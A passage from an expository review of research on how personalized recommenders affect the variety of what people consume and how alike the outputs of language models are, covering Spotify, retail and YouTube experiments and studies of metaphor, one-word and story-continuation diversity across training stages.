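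The 852,937 participants were paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw a row of ten suggestions labeled "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. Spotify randomly assigned them to two groups, whose rows differed only in how the podcasts were chosen. The control group got the ten podcasts most popular with users of the same gender, age group and country. The treatment group got ten podcasts that a neural network had picked for each person based on their music listening and demographic details.

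The personalized row raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%. The increase came entirely from getting more people to try a podcast. The number of people who played at least one rose by 36.33%, while people who would have played one anyway played very slightly fewer. This fits the loss of value from pooling in the three-picture example, although playing a podcast once doesn't mean enjoying it.

Holtz and colleagues measured the variety in each person's listening by sorting podcasts into Spotify's 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, and calculating the entropy of each listener's streams. Among people who played any podcasts, average entropy was 11.51% lower with personalization. The personalized row also changed who listened, so this difference isn't a clean causal estimate. A later version of the paper estimates the effect on people who would have listened in either group and finds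 a similar fall, 11.29%. That estimate depends on age, gender and account age capturing the differences between these people and those who listened only because of personalization.

The fall is small in absolute terms, at about 0.07 units of entropy. This implies average entropy of roughly 0.62 with the popular row and 0.55 with the personalized one, equivalent to about 1.86 and 1.73 equally common categories.

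If people who played nothing count as having zero variety, personalization raised average variety by 21.16%, because more people played something. Both figures are correct, but the first is more relevant to filter bubbles, which concern how varied people's listening is once they start.

Personalization increased the differences between listeners while reducing variety for each one. Holtz and colleagues compared each listener's mix of categories with the average mix and found that the typical distance was 5.96% greater with personalization. In the terms used earlier, the experiment moved people away from the shared default and toward the personalization row.

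These two results partly overlap. Total variety consists of variety within individuals and variety between them, so if the overall mix stays the same, a fall in variety within individuals means a rise in variety between them. The 5.96% rise therefore doesn't show that total variety increased.

The best evidence on overall listening comes from individual podcasts rather than categories. Among the 1,000 most popular podcasts in each group, the Gini coefficient for streams was 0.692 in the control group and 0.642 in the treatment group. Personalization therefore spread listening over more titles and shifted some of it away from the hits. The control group's lists already differed by age, gender and country, so a single chart for everyone would probably have concentrated listening even more and made the contrast larger.

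The experiment shows the effect of one round of personalized suggestions on people who were new to podcasts. It did not test the feedback loop, because Spotify calculated the suggestions beforehand and didn't update them during the two weeks, and the row disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast.

With personalization, within-person variety was 17.70% lower among streams that started on the home screen, but only 3.31% lower among streams that started elsewhere in the app, where people searched or used their own libraries. After the experiment ended, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. Holtz and colleagues read this as a return to normal habits, which is plausible for the first weeks of May. The June and July data are weaker evidence for this, because Spotify gave everyone the personalized version of the row in late May.

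### Algorithmic and self-directed listening

Research on music listening offers a much larger sample, but without random assignment. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied more than 100 million subscribers, who played songs about 70 billion times over 28 days in July 2019. The researchers used about 850 million playlists to represent each song as a vector, placing songs that often appear on the same playlist close together. They scored each listener by the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the songs that person played and the average of those vectors, so a high score means narrow listening.

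A higher score means less variety in what a person listens to. If all the song vectors have length one, a listener's within-person variance equals 1 minus the square of the score. A score of 0.5, about the middle of the range for active listeners, gives a variance of 0.75, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.19. Unlike a count of genres, the score also reflects that two Beatles songs are more alike than a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

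Anderson and colleagues compared the variety of songs each listener found through searches, their own collections or user-made playlists with the variety of songs Spotify selected for them. The self-directed listening was almost always more varied. Listeners whose range widened over a year also tended to shift from Spotify's selections toward their own playlists.

Anderson and colleagues say that their data don't show that algorithms narrow people's taste. People may turn to a radio station when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new. The study also can't show whether personalization in particular goes with narrower listening, because its category for Spotify's selections combines automatically personalized playlists with charts and playlists put together by editors.

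It does suggest that companies have a reason to care about variety within each person's taste. Among equally active listeners, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year than those with narrow tastes and, if they used the free version, up to 35 points more likely to subscribe. Again, this may only mean that keen music fans both listen widely and stay.

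### The retail experiment

A randomized experiment at a large North American retailer seems to contradict the podcast result. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) analyzed data on 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Some users saw "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations, some saw recommendations based on product views instead of purchases, and others saw none.

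Recommendations concentrated sales on fewer products across a wide range of categories, especially when they were based on purchase data. The range of products each shopper bought did not necessarily narrow and sometimes widened. Lee and Hosanagar argue that recommendations helped people explore, but similar people explored the same products. Sales of niche products rose, but by a smaller percentage than sales of popular ones. For example, if niche sales rise from 10 to 12 while sales of popular products rise from 90 to 138, the niche share falls from 10% to 8%.

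Holtz and colleagues illustrate the pattern with four people who each consume a different work, A, B, C or D. A recommender leads all four to consume both A and B. Each person's range doubles, the differences between people disappear, and the group's range falls from four works to two.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in the algorithms, settings and measures explain why Spotify's recommendations had the opposite effect. The measures can't be the whole explanation, because they also calculate a Gini coefficient for individual titles in their appendix, much as Lee and Hosanagar do for products, and it still moved in the opposite direction.

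The comparison groups probably matter more. Lee and Hosanagar's control shoppers browsed without recommendations, while Spotify's control listeners got a list of popular podcasts. Personalized suggestions could easily concentrate choices more than free browsing does but less than a popularity list does, in which case the two experiments don't conflict.

The retailer's system was also only weakly personal. It started from the product on the screen, so two people with different tastes who looked at the same kettle could see the same suggestions. It also needed past purchases or views, which favors products that already have many. Spotify's network, by contrast, predicted podcasts from each person's own music history.

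### Does more personalization produce more sameness?

Leek's claim can now be split into versions that the experiments can test.

The podcast experiment supports the claim of "sameness" if that means each person gets a narrower range, but the effect was small. Holtz and colleagues also cite Claussen, Peukert and Sen's (2019) experiment on a news website, in which personalization narrowed what individual readers saw, even in sections that weren't personalized.

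The podcast experiment contradicts the claim that personalization makes people more like each other or concentrates a culture's attention on fewer works. Replacing a pooled list with a personal one made listeners more different from each other and spread their listening over more titles. A system that always gives each person its single best guess resembles a model at temperature zero, but that guess varies from person to person.

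The retail experiment is the best support for the claim, since recommendations there did concentrate sales. But it shows only that adding a certain kind of recommender to a shop produced more sameness than having none, not that making a recommender more personal does so. According to Lee and Hosanagar's summary, *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) found that recommendations based on the attributes of works made people's consumption overlap more and also spread sales over more works. Overlap between people can therefore increase while attention as a whole becomes less concentrated.

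These experiments leave open whether years of retraining might gradually make people more alike, even if a single round of personalization makes them more different. The only evidence on this here comes from the simulations with retraining, where overlap between people rose sharply on Amazon with some recommenders and barely changed on Last.fm. So personalization may make people more alike in particular systems, especially ones that rely on popularity, but it doesn't do so as a general rule.

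### Do narrow recommendations change people?

Most of the studies above measure what people consume. The stronger worry about filter bubbles is that consuming a narrow range of content changes what people think or like, so that they keep choosing a narrow range even when they're free to choose more widely. The best experiments on this question are about politics.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a video site that mimicked YouTube and controlled its recommendations to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes", chains of recommendations that lead toward more partisan videos. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania article *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered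 questions about their views.

Liu and colleagues report that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes in the short term. Their design is strong for this question because they chose who got which recommendations. An observational study can't easily tell whether a partisan playlist made someone partisan or the other way around. There could still be an effect too small to measure in one session, and small shifts could add up over years of daily viewing.

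Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Levy (2021) as showing that algorithmic exposure can increase polarization, and Guess and colleagues (2023) as finding that filter bubbles had no short-term effect on political attitudes. They also cite Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), who found chains of YouTube recommendations leading to more extreme content. That last finding concerns what YouTube recommends, so it is compatible with little change in what viewers believe.

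Taste might respond quite differently. Many people have firm views on immigration or gun laws before they open a video site, but someone who has never heard Ethiopian jazz has no opinion of it. That could make taste easier to shift. The shift could also matter less, since liking one genre doesn't require disliking others. The podcast effects faded quickly, which suggests that a short period of personalized recommendations doesn't change listening habits for long, but an experiment on taste would need months of exposure and a test of what people like afterward, outside the system that made the recommendations.

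### From recommenders to generators

A recommender selects existing works and a generator makes new ones, but the choice between a pooled and a personal score is the same for both. The podcast experiment is the closest real test of that choice. Its results had the same pattern as the three-picture example, in which separate rewards narrowed what each person saw and widened the range across people. It is reasonable to expect the same pattern from a personalized image generator, but the effect sizes (11.51% and 5.96%) were measured on podcast categories in 2019 and shouldn't be applied to images.

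The retail result transfers less well to generative models. Sales concentrated partly because the recommender couldn't suggest products that had no history of purchases or views. A generator can make a picture without any such history, and it can serve a taste so rare that no existing work fits it. But the tendencies it learns in pretraining are a comparable bias, and they can persist after personalization, just as a personalized recommender can still favor hits.

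Podcast listeners could also look beyond their recommendations by searching the rest of Spotify's catalog, and what they found there was only slightly less varied than what the control group found. A user of an image generator can type a different prompt but has to know what to ask for, and can't browse unfamiliar pictures unless the developer provides them. Spotify's row also showed ten options at once, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer, so the user may never learn what the alternatives were.

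Recommenders can also influence what gets made, but slowly. Chaney and colleagues note that companies such as Amazon and Netflix use data on what their customers watched to produce new shows, so a recommender can eventually change the catalog as well as the order in which people see it. A generator has no such delay, because a style it stops producing disappears from its output immediately, although human artists can keep working in that style.

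The feedback loop also applies to generators, because users can only choose among the outputs they see. If a generator rarely makes ink drawings, its developer will collect few comparisons that include one, and the next reward model will be trained on little evidence that anyone likes them. For recommenders, Chaney and colleagues advise companies to record what the system showed people as well as what they chose. In a preliminary test, they weighted the training data to correct for the recommender's influence, which raised enjoyment and made users less alike. A developer of image generators could keep the same kind of record, and could test the current model by showing some users styles it predicts they are unlikely to enjoy.

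## How alike the answers of different language models are

Recommenders choose among works that people have already made, so experiments on them can't show how alike generated works are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure this for language models. The researchers collected 26,070 real chatbot requests that had no single right answer and used 100 of them for the main test. More than 70 models answered each of those requests 50 times, and the paper gives detailed results for 25 of the models. The sampling settings allowed a lot of randomness, so a model capable of varied answers had ample chance to produce them.

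For each model and request, the researchers calculated the average embedding similarity between the 50 answers. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some of the closest pairs came from competing companies. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

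If these figures mean what they seem to, people who switched from one model to another would get much the same answers, which would be a problem for those who want many opinionated models.

### The metaphor about time

The paper's most famous example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot 1,250 answers from 25 models along the two directions in which the answers' vectors varied most. The plot had two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

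Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this description in September 2026. They collected 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. They did the same with 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 older models.

| Time compared to | New data, all 750 answers | New data, 617 answers with one metaphor | Original researchers' data |
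|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Thief | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of metaphors | 6.23 | 1.86 | 7.11 |

In the first and last columns, an answer that offers several metaphors counts once for each. In every column, one metaphor dominates and many others are rare, and the weaver is never a close second. The plot was misleading because two directions captured only 18 to 19% of the variation in the original researchers' data.

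The effective numbers depend heavily on answers that list several options. In the new data, 132 answers offered several metaphors instead of choosing one, and 125 of those came from three of Google's Gemini models. Excluding all 132 lowers the effective number from 6.23 to 1.86. In the older data, a single model wrote long brainstorming lists, and removing it lowers the number from 7.11 to 2.05.

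So the correction doesn't make the models look more creative. The new answers that commit to one metaphor have an effective number of clusters slightly below 2, the value that two equally common clusters would give. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but point out that the rare metaphors already turn up in response to an ordinary request, which suggests a developer might be able to bring them out without retraining the model.

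They also show that the time example is close to the worst case, because answers about time are unusually alike. They picked twelve topics before collecting any data, then had a language model sort 100 answers on each topic by main idea. The most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time and 72% about change, but only 24% about food and 23% about nature.

### Choosing a baseline

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to different requests as their baseline, and the similarity between those was 0.1 to 0.2. One such pair, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, was a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. This baseline is very easy to exceed, because any two people's answers to the same request would be more alike than that.

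Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter baseline pairs answers to the same request that express different ideas. They found that, in Jiang and colleagues' data, 20% of these pairs still had a similarity score above 0.8 when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 32% did when a clustering algorithm sorted them.

Some of the effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The 61% comes from a run with settings meant to increase variety, so the figure for ordinary settings is probably at least as high. The ratio is rough because Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of pairs but may have calculated it like the 79%, by counting requests whose average similarity passed the threshold.

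The stricter baseline could also be too strict, because any style that all models share raises the baseline and so hides some of the sameness that critics complain about.

Another measure in *Artificial Hivemind* has the same difficulty. The researchers pooled 1,250 answers to each request, picked out the 50 most similar, and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about 8. If each model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 would be like a random draw and include about 22 models, since each model has roughly a 12.5% chance of being left out. But nobody knows what the count would be for 25 writers as varied as people would like.

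Even a single set of measurements can support opposite headlines. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested 18 models on 279 open-ended requests. The average distance between two answers (1 minus their similarity) was 0.101 for answers from the same model, 0.176 for answers from different models, and 0.895 for random pairs, most of which answered different requests. They express the similarity between models as a fraction of the similarity within a model, counting random pairs as zero:

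(0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.905

By this calculation, answers from different models are about 90% as alike as answers from the same model. But 0.176 is also 74% larger than 0.101, so it is equally correct to say that answers from different models are much further apart. The 90% figure is high largely because random pairs are so different.

Jiang and colleagues make narrower claims in the current version of their paper. They now describe the time metaphors as "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" and say that random pairs are "not a matched baseline".

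### Models compared with people

For culture, the most important baseline is what people would have written themselves, but it is hard to get. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

In the most closely matched comparison so far, *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave the same three creativity tests to 102 people and seven models, each from a different developer. In one test, participants listed unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork or a pair of pants. In another, they started from a given word and wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In the third, they named ten words that were as unrelated as possible. All three tests produce short lists, so habits of grammar and layout should affect the results less than they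 would in stories.

| Test | Average distance between two models | Average distance between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On every test, the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. The models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two tests and slightly lower on the third. Someone who saw only one model's answers could reasonably find them creative and couldn't tell that the other six models had given similar ones.

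Wenger and Kenett checked whether phrasing explained the gap. When they kept only the one-word answers to the unusual-uses test, the average distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. That gap is about half the original, so phrasing may account for some of the difference but probably not all of it. They also checked whether their online participants had used chatbots by comparing their answers with those of people who had taken the tests in person in earlier studies, which were about as varied.

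Using models from different companies barely increased the variety of answers. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance among five of Meta's Llama models was 0.441, compared with 0.445 between models from different developers.

These models are from 2024, and results from listing uses for a fork may not apply to writing short stories. Still, this is stronger evidence of homogenization than the similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind*, because it includes the people whose work models might replace.

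### Asking for one word

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, compares models' one-word answers without using embeddings. Parikh asked each model 96 questions, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and told it to reply with one word. Two answers match only if they are the same word, apart from plurals and spelling variants, so nobody has to choose a similarity threshold. The first runs, in July 2026, covered 44 models, and the October version covers 105.

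Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees, and hammer made up 95% of the answers about tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. Answers about virtues varied the most, with the most common, honesty, making up 23%. When Parikh asked the models to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Word frequency doesn't explain this, since "serendipity" ranks 113th among the 122 different words the models gave by how often people use them.

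Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given everyone else's:

surprisal of an answer = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match it)

If half of the other models' answers are "oak", "oak" scores 1 bit, and an answer with a one-eighth share scores 3 bits. (A small correction keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.) A model's score is the average over all its answers, so a low score means it usually gives the same answers as the others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30. Each extra bit halves the share, so Phi-4's answers were typically about 20 times rarer among other models than Claude Opus 4.5's. Some were rare because they were wrong, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

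When models don't name the favorite, they often name the same second choice. Among condiments other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. Among fruits other than apple, 77% were mango.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who had listed examples of each category in a 2004 study. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first answers in 18 of the 20. On average, the favorite took 69% of models' answers and 36% of students'. Oak took 95% of models' answers and 31% of students' in its category. Pooling eight answers from each model could distort this comparison, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete data. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

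This comparison is less well matched than Wenger and Kenett's, because the students listed as many examples as they could and the models gave one. In one of the exceptions, 66% of the students named the United States when asked for a country, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. People who share a background can also give very uniform answers, so a group from one country probably understates how varied people are across the world.

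The census measures agreement precisely, but on a task where agreement is often harmless. Someone who wants the name of a tree may be happy with oak. It would be more worrying if a thousand people asked for a story set in a forest and all got oaks, but we can't tell from one-word answers whether that happens.

### Similar ideas in different words

The studies so far mostly treat similarity as one thing, but a reader might care about an answer's ideas, its wording or its layout. Qiu and colleagues asked eight people to judge how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and, separately, in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the judgments of meaning and only 0.14 with the judgments of form, which was too weak to distinguish from chance. Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation with the judgments of meaning to 0.61.

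They then compared the 18 models on 25 measures, using a scale where 0 means that different models' answers are no more alike than random pairs and 1 means that they are as alike as answers from the same model. Embedding similarity scored 0.905, two measures of shared wording scored 0.505 and 0.341, and the phrases that models use to open and close their answers scored about 0.1. So models tend to express similar content in noticeably different words. This is more reassuring for people worried about repeated phrasing than for people worried that everyone will get the same plot.

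Over time, each model's own answers seem to be growing more alike, while the differences between models seem to be growing. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The variety of a model's own answers clearly changed on 22 measures and declined on 17 of them. The differences between models clearly changed on 21 measures and increased on 14 of them. Embedding distance between models fell by 10%, which alone would suggest convergence, but sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%.

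The one-word answers in Parikh's study don't show a general trend either. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models mostly gave more conventional answers than older ones, but several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones. Surprisal fell overall, but the decline was no longer clear once Parikh compared models of similar size.

For someone who uses only one assistant, the decline in that model's variety probably matters more than the differences between models. Its answers may become more alike even as other assistants come to answer differently.

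### Is the variety lost or unused?

If models can no longer produce the rarer answers, developers will have to change the training. If they still can but seldom do, a better prompt might be enough, and a company could add one automatically.

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that the similarity between answers had to be reduced through training. They had tried min-p, a way of choosing each word that adjusts to the model's confidence and that its inventors had promoted as increasing variety, but the answers stayed very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this shows little, because the inventors' own tests with human judges don't show that min-p increases variety. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call the way models choose words "an important part of the solution".

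Schaeffer and colleagues instead changed the prompt, testing five new versions of the request for a metaphor on all 12 topics with all 15 models. The most effective version described the model as a poet known for startling images and for avoiding clichés. It raised total variance by about 30%, from 0.341 to 0.443. The effective number of directions in which the answers varied, which is calculated much like the Vendi score, rose from 44 to 120. The answers were about a quarter shorter than before, so extra length can't explain the increase.

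It's less clear that the poet prompt produced new ideas. Among the answers that a language model could sort by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance. The share of answers that didn't fit any group about doubled, from 20% to around 40%. The researchers counted an idea only if at least ten answers in a sample of 100 shared it, so the unsorted answers could include many new ideas that each appeared once or twice, or just odd wording with no clear idea behind it. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

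The extra variance under the poet prompt came from each model giving a wider range of answers. The models' typical answers didn't move further apart, as measured by the angles between them. This kind of prompt therefore seems better suited to making default answers diverse than to making models distinct from one another.

Wenger and Kenett got a similar result when they told models to think imaginatively and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models on the unusual-uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, which closed about 40% of the gap with people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492. Perhaps almost any unusual instruction moves models away from their standard answers.

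The menus of time metaphors are further evidence that models can give more varied answers than they usually do. Of the 37 things that the new answers compared time to, 26 appeared only in menus. When a model had to give one metaphor, it usually chose the river, but when it offered several, it came up with others. A menu gives users a real choice, but they all choose from nearly the same options. By Schaeffer and colleagues' counts, 116 of the 132 menus included a sculptor.

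Parikh found the same thing with fruit. When 44 models had to name a fruit, they gave 4 different answers, with one shared favorite. Asking for an unusual fruit raised the number of different answers to 12, but 44% of the responses were durian and another 34% were rambutan.

In all these tests, every model got the same instruction. A personalized system would give the model different instructions for different people, perhaps asking for a tropical fruit for one and something sour for another. That could make answers vary much more than asking everyone's model to be original, but none of these tests tried it.

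## Which stage of training narrows the writing

Models seem to keep some variety that they rarely use, since a different prompt can bring out rarer answers. To find out which stage of training narrows the writing, researchers take models whose developers published a copy after each stage, give every copy the same requests, and compare how varied the answers are.

The stage matters because personalization addresses only the narrowing that comes from pooling different raters' preferences, and a model's own raters can't have caused any narrowing that happened before preference tuning.

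### The early evidence against RLHF

In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduces the variety of a model's output compared with instruction tuning. They instruction-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then tuned it further against a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

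After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and in their embeddings. A third measure, based on how often sentences from two summaries imply or contradict each other, did not change meaningfully. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the instruction-tuned model, without further training the instruction-tuned model. Across different posts, these summaries were at least as varied as that model's usual ones on the first two measures. So selecting by a pooled score didn't make the summaries more alike on those measures, although picking one of 16 is a fairly weak way to maximize a score.

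When the researchers raised the penalty for moving away from the instruction-tuned model, quality fell, as they expected, but variety fell too. This is puzzling because, in theory, a large enough penalty should leave the model unchanged, with all its variety. Perhaps the training runs ended far from the theoretical optimum.

The study's results on variety cover only summaries. Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful differences, which Kirk and colleagues attributed to using measures designed for short texts. They also didn't measure the base model's variety, so they couldn't tell how much of it instruction tuning had already removed.

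### Continuing New Yorker stories

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model at four stages of training, as a base model, after instruction tuning, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers took 3,023 stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, cut each one off at four different points, had each version of the model continue it, and compared the continuations with the original text. They did the same with 230 stories from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish.

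They measured thematic movement by turning each sentence into a vector and calculating its distance from the previous one. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. Four distances of 1.1 give 0, while distances of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4 give about 0.16. A high figure means a story stays on one subject for a while and then changes it abruptly. They also used one model to label each sentence's main emotion and another to represent its style.

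| New Yorker stories | Human | Base | Instruction tuning | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Surprise or curiosity (% of sentences) | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Conflict (% of sentences) | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Neutral (% of sentences) | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Variance of style across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

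Thematic unevenness was 8.0% below the human level in the base model, 15.1% below after instruction tuning and 22.2% below in the final model. The final model's average jump between subjects was slightly larger than the human authors', but its jumps were more uniform in size. Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each continuation and measured how much unevenness this removed. By that test, about four-fifths of the gap between the final model and the human authors came from sentence order.

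Instruction tuning brought the combined share of surprise, curiosity and conflict close to the human level, and preference tuning then took it well below. These emotions made up 41.0% of the human sentences, 79.2% of the base model's, 36.6% after instruction tuning and 22.0% after preference tuning with DPO. Li and colleagues write that all three emotion measures ended further from the human level than the base model had been, in the opposite direction, but their figures show this only for neutral sentences, and by a small margin. The share of conflict, for example, was 26.7 points above the human level in the base model and 12.3 points below it in the final model.

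The base model's continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors. Some of its huge range of style was therefore probably messy text, and losing that range isn't necessarily bad.

#### The change of prompt

The difference between the base model and the instruction-tuned copy is hard to interpret because they got different prompts. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the tuned copies received it in a chat format with instructions to keep the same tone, style and voice. Li and colleagues therefore reran the base model with the instructions added as plain text.

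On the New Yorker stories, the instructions alone cut the base model's stylistic variance from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70. Instruction tuning lowered it further to 0.52, and DPO to 0.34. Most of the apparent effect of instruction tuning on style in these stories therefore came from the prompt. In the other two collections, the instructions made little difference. The researchers recalculated every figure for this test, so the base model's 3.02 differs from its figure in the table.

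With the instructions, the base model's unevenness in theme rose from 0.093 to 0.100, almost the human figure of 0.101. Unevenness fell to 0.086 after instruction tuning and 0.079 after DPO, so about two-thirds of the loss happened during instruction tuning.

This control leaves out the special markers that the chat format adds around a request. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that such markers make answers to open-ended requests more alike, so the format could still explain some of the remaining loss of variety at the first step.

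The tuned copies all got the same prompt, which makes comparisons between them cleaner. Each copy wrote five continuations of every opening. The variance of style among those five was 0.83 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 0.37 times after preference tuning with DPO, and 0.43 times at the end of training. This measure is the closest to what one user would see by asking repeatedly, and it shows most of the narrowing happening during preference tuning.

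#### Literary fiction lost the most

In the model's continuations of the *New Yorker* stories, the share of surprise, curiosity and conflict ended 20.3 points below the human level, compared with 6.7 for the workshop stories and 5.6 for StoryStar. The *New Yorker* stories had much more of these emotions to begin with, while the model ended up with nearly the same mix whatever it was continuing. The share differed by up to 17.8 points between the human collections, but by at most 3.3 between the model's continuations of them. Style converged even more. Theme is an exception, since the loss for StoryStar was about as large as for *The New Yorker*.

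This is discouraging for simple kinds of personalization. Even with at least 40% of an author's story and an explicit instruction to match its style, the model drifted toward one common style. Most users reveal less than that about their taste. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether the results felt flat, so it's unclear how much of this drift people would notice.

### Planting metaphors in the training data

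Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that sameness begins in pretraining and that later stages reveal or amplify it. They first had tuned copies of two model families answer 100 of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had collected, 50 times each. These are the average embedding similarities between a copy's answers to the same request:

| Model | Instruction tuning | DPO | Final |
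|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, and they call the later increase in similarity modest. This conclusion fits OLMo better than Tülu. Variance is proportional to 1 minus the average similarity, so DPO removed about a third of the remaining variance in Tülu's answers and about 14% in OLMo's. The smaller Tülu model's similarity of 0.706 is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured between answers that expressed different ideas. They used different requests, but the figure suggests that Tülu may not have converged much before DPO.

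Preference tuning seems to have made answers more similar overall, but the same requests tended to produce the most uniform answers at every stage.

Fortier and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning can create a shared answer by training a base Llama model on 30 metaphors and 950 ordinary requests with answers. The metaphors taught the model the form "X is a Y" but covered none of the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The trained model still favored one comparison for most of the topics, such as a river for time and a shadow for doubt. These comparisons must have come from pretraining, because the new examples didn't contain them.

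The researchers then planted one metaphor per topic in the training data and trained the model again. The result depended on how common the planted comparison already was:

- A comparison that was already the favorite rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers.
- The sixth most common comparison reached only 1% to 12%.
- Implausible comparisons with food failed to take hold. One of them described time as a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon.

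But the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the researchers repeated it five to seven times. This undercuts their conclusion that instruction tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Seven copies are less than 1% of the training examples, and a commercial training set could easily repeat a stock phrase that often.

#### Getting a base model to converge

Fortier and colleagues also made base models converge without further training. When the models completed a sentence that began "Here is a metaphor about time", their answers varied. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, as a chatbot might, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. OLMo compared it to a thief in 85% of its answers, and Qwen did so in 76%.

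Examples had a similar effect. After three very familiar metaphors, Llama used the river 82% of the time. After three less conventional ones, it used the river 27% of the time and spread most of its other answers over 26 comparisons.

Base models strongly favor certain metaphors, but the prompt affects which one appears, and later training may too. The base OLMo model most often described time as a thief, but time is a river in every sample answer that Fortier and colleagues print from the tuned OLMo models. Pretraining may supply a few strong candidates, and later training may select among them. That would help explain why models from different companies converge on the same metaphor.

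A habit that a model learns in pretraining may also have come from another model's preference tuning. Qwen converged with less prompting than the others, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining text may have contained more examples resembling chatbot answers. As base models learn from more of this text, their habits reflect human writing less.

### Elias in the lighthouse

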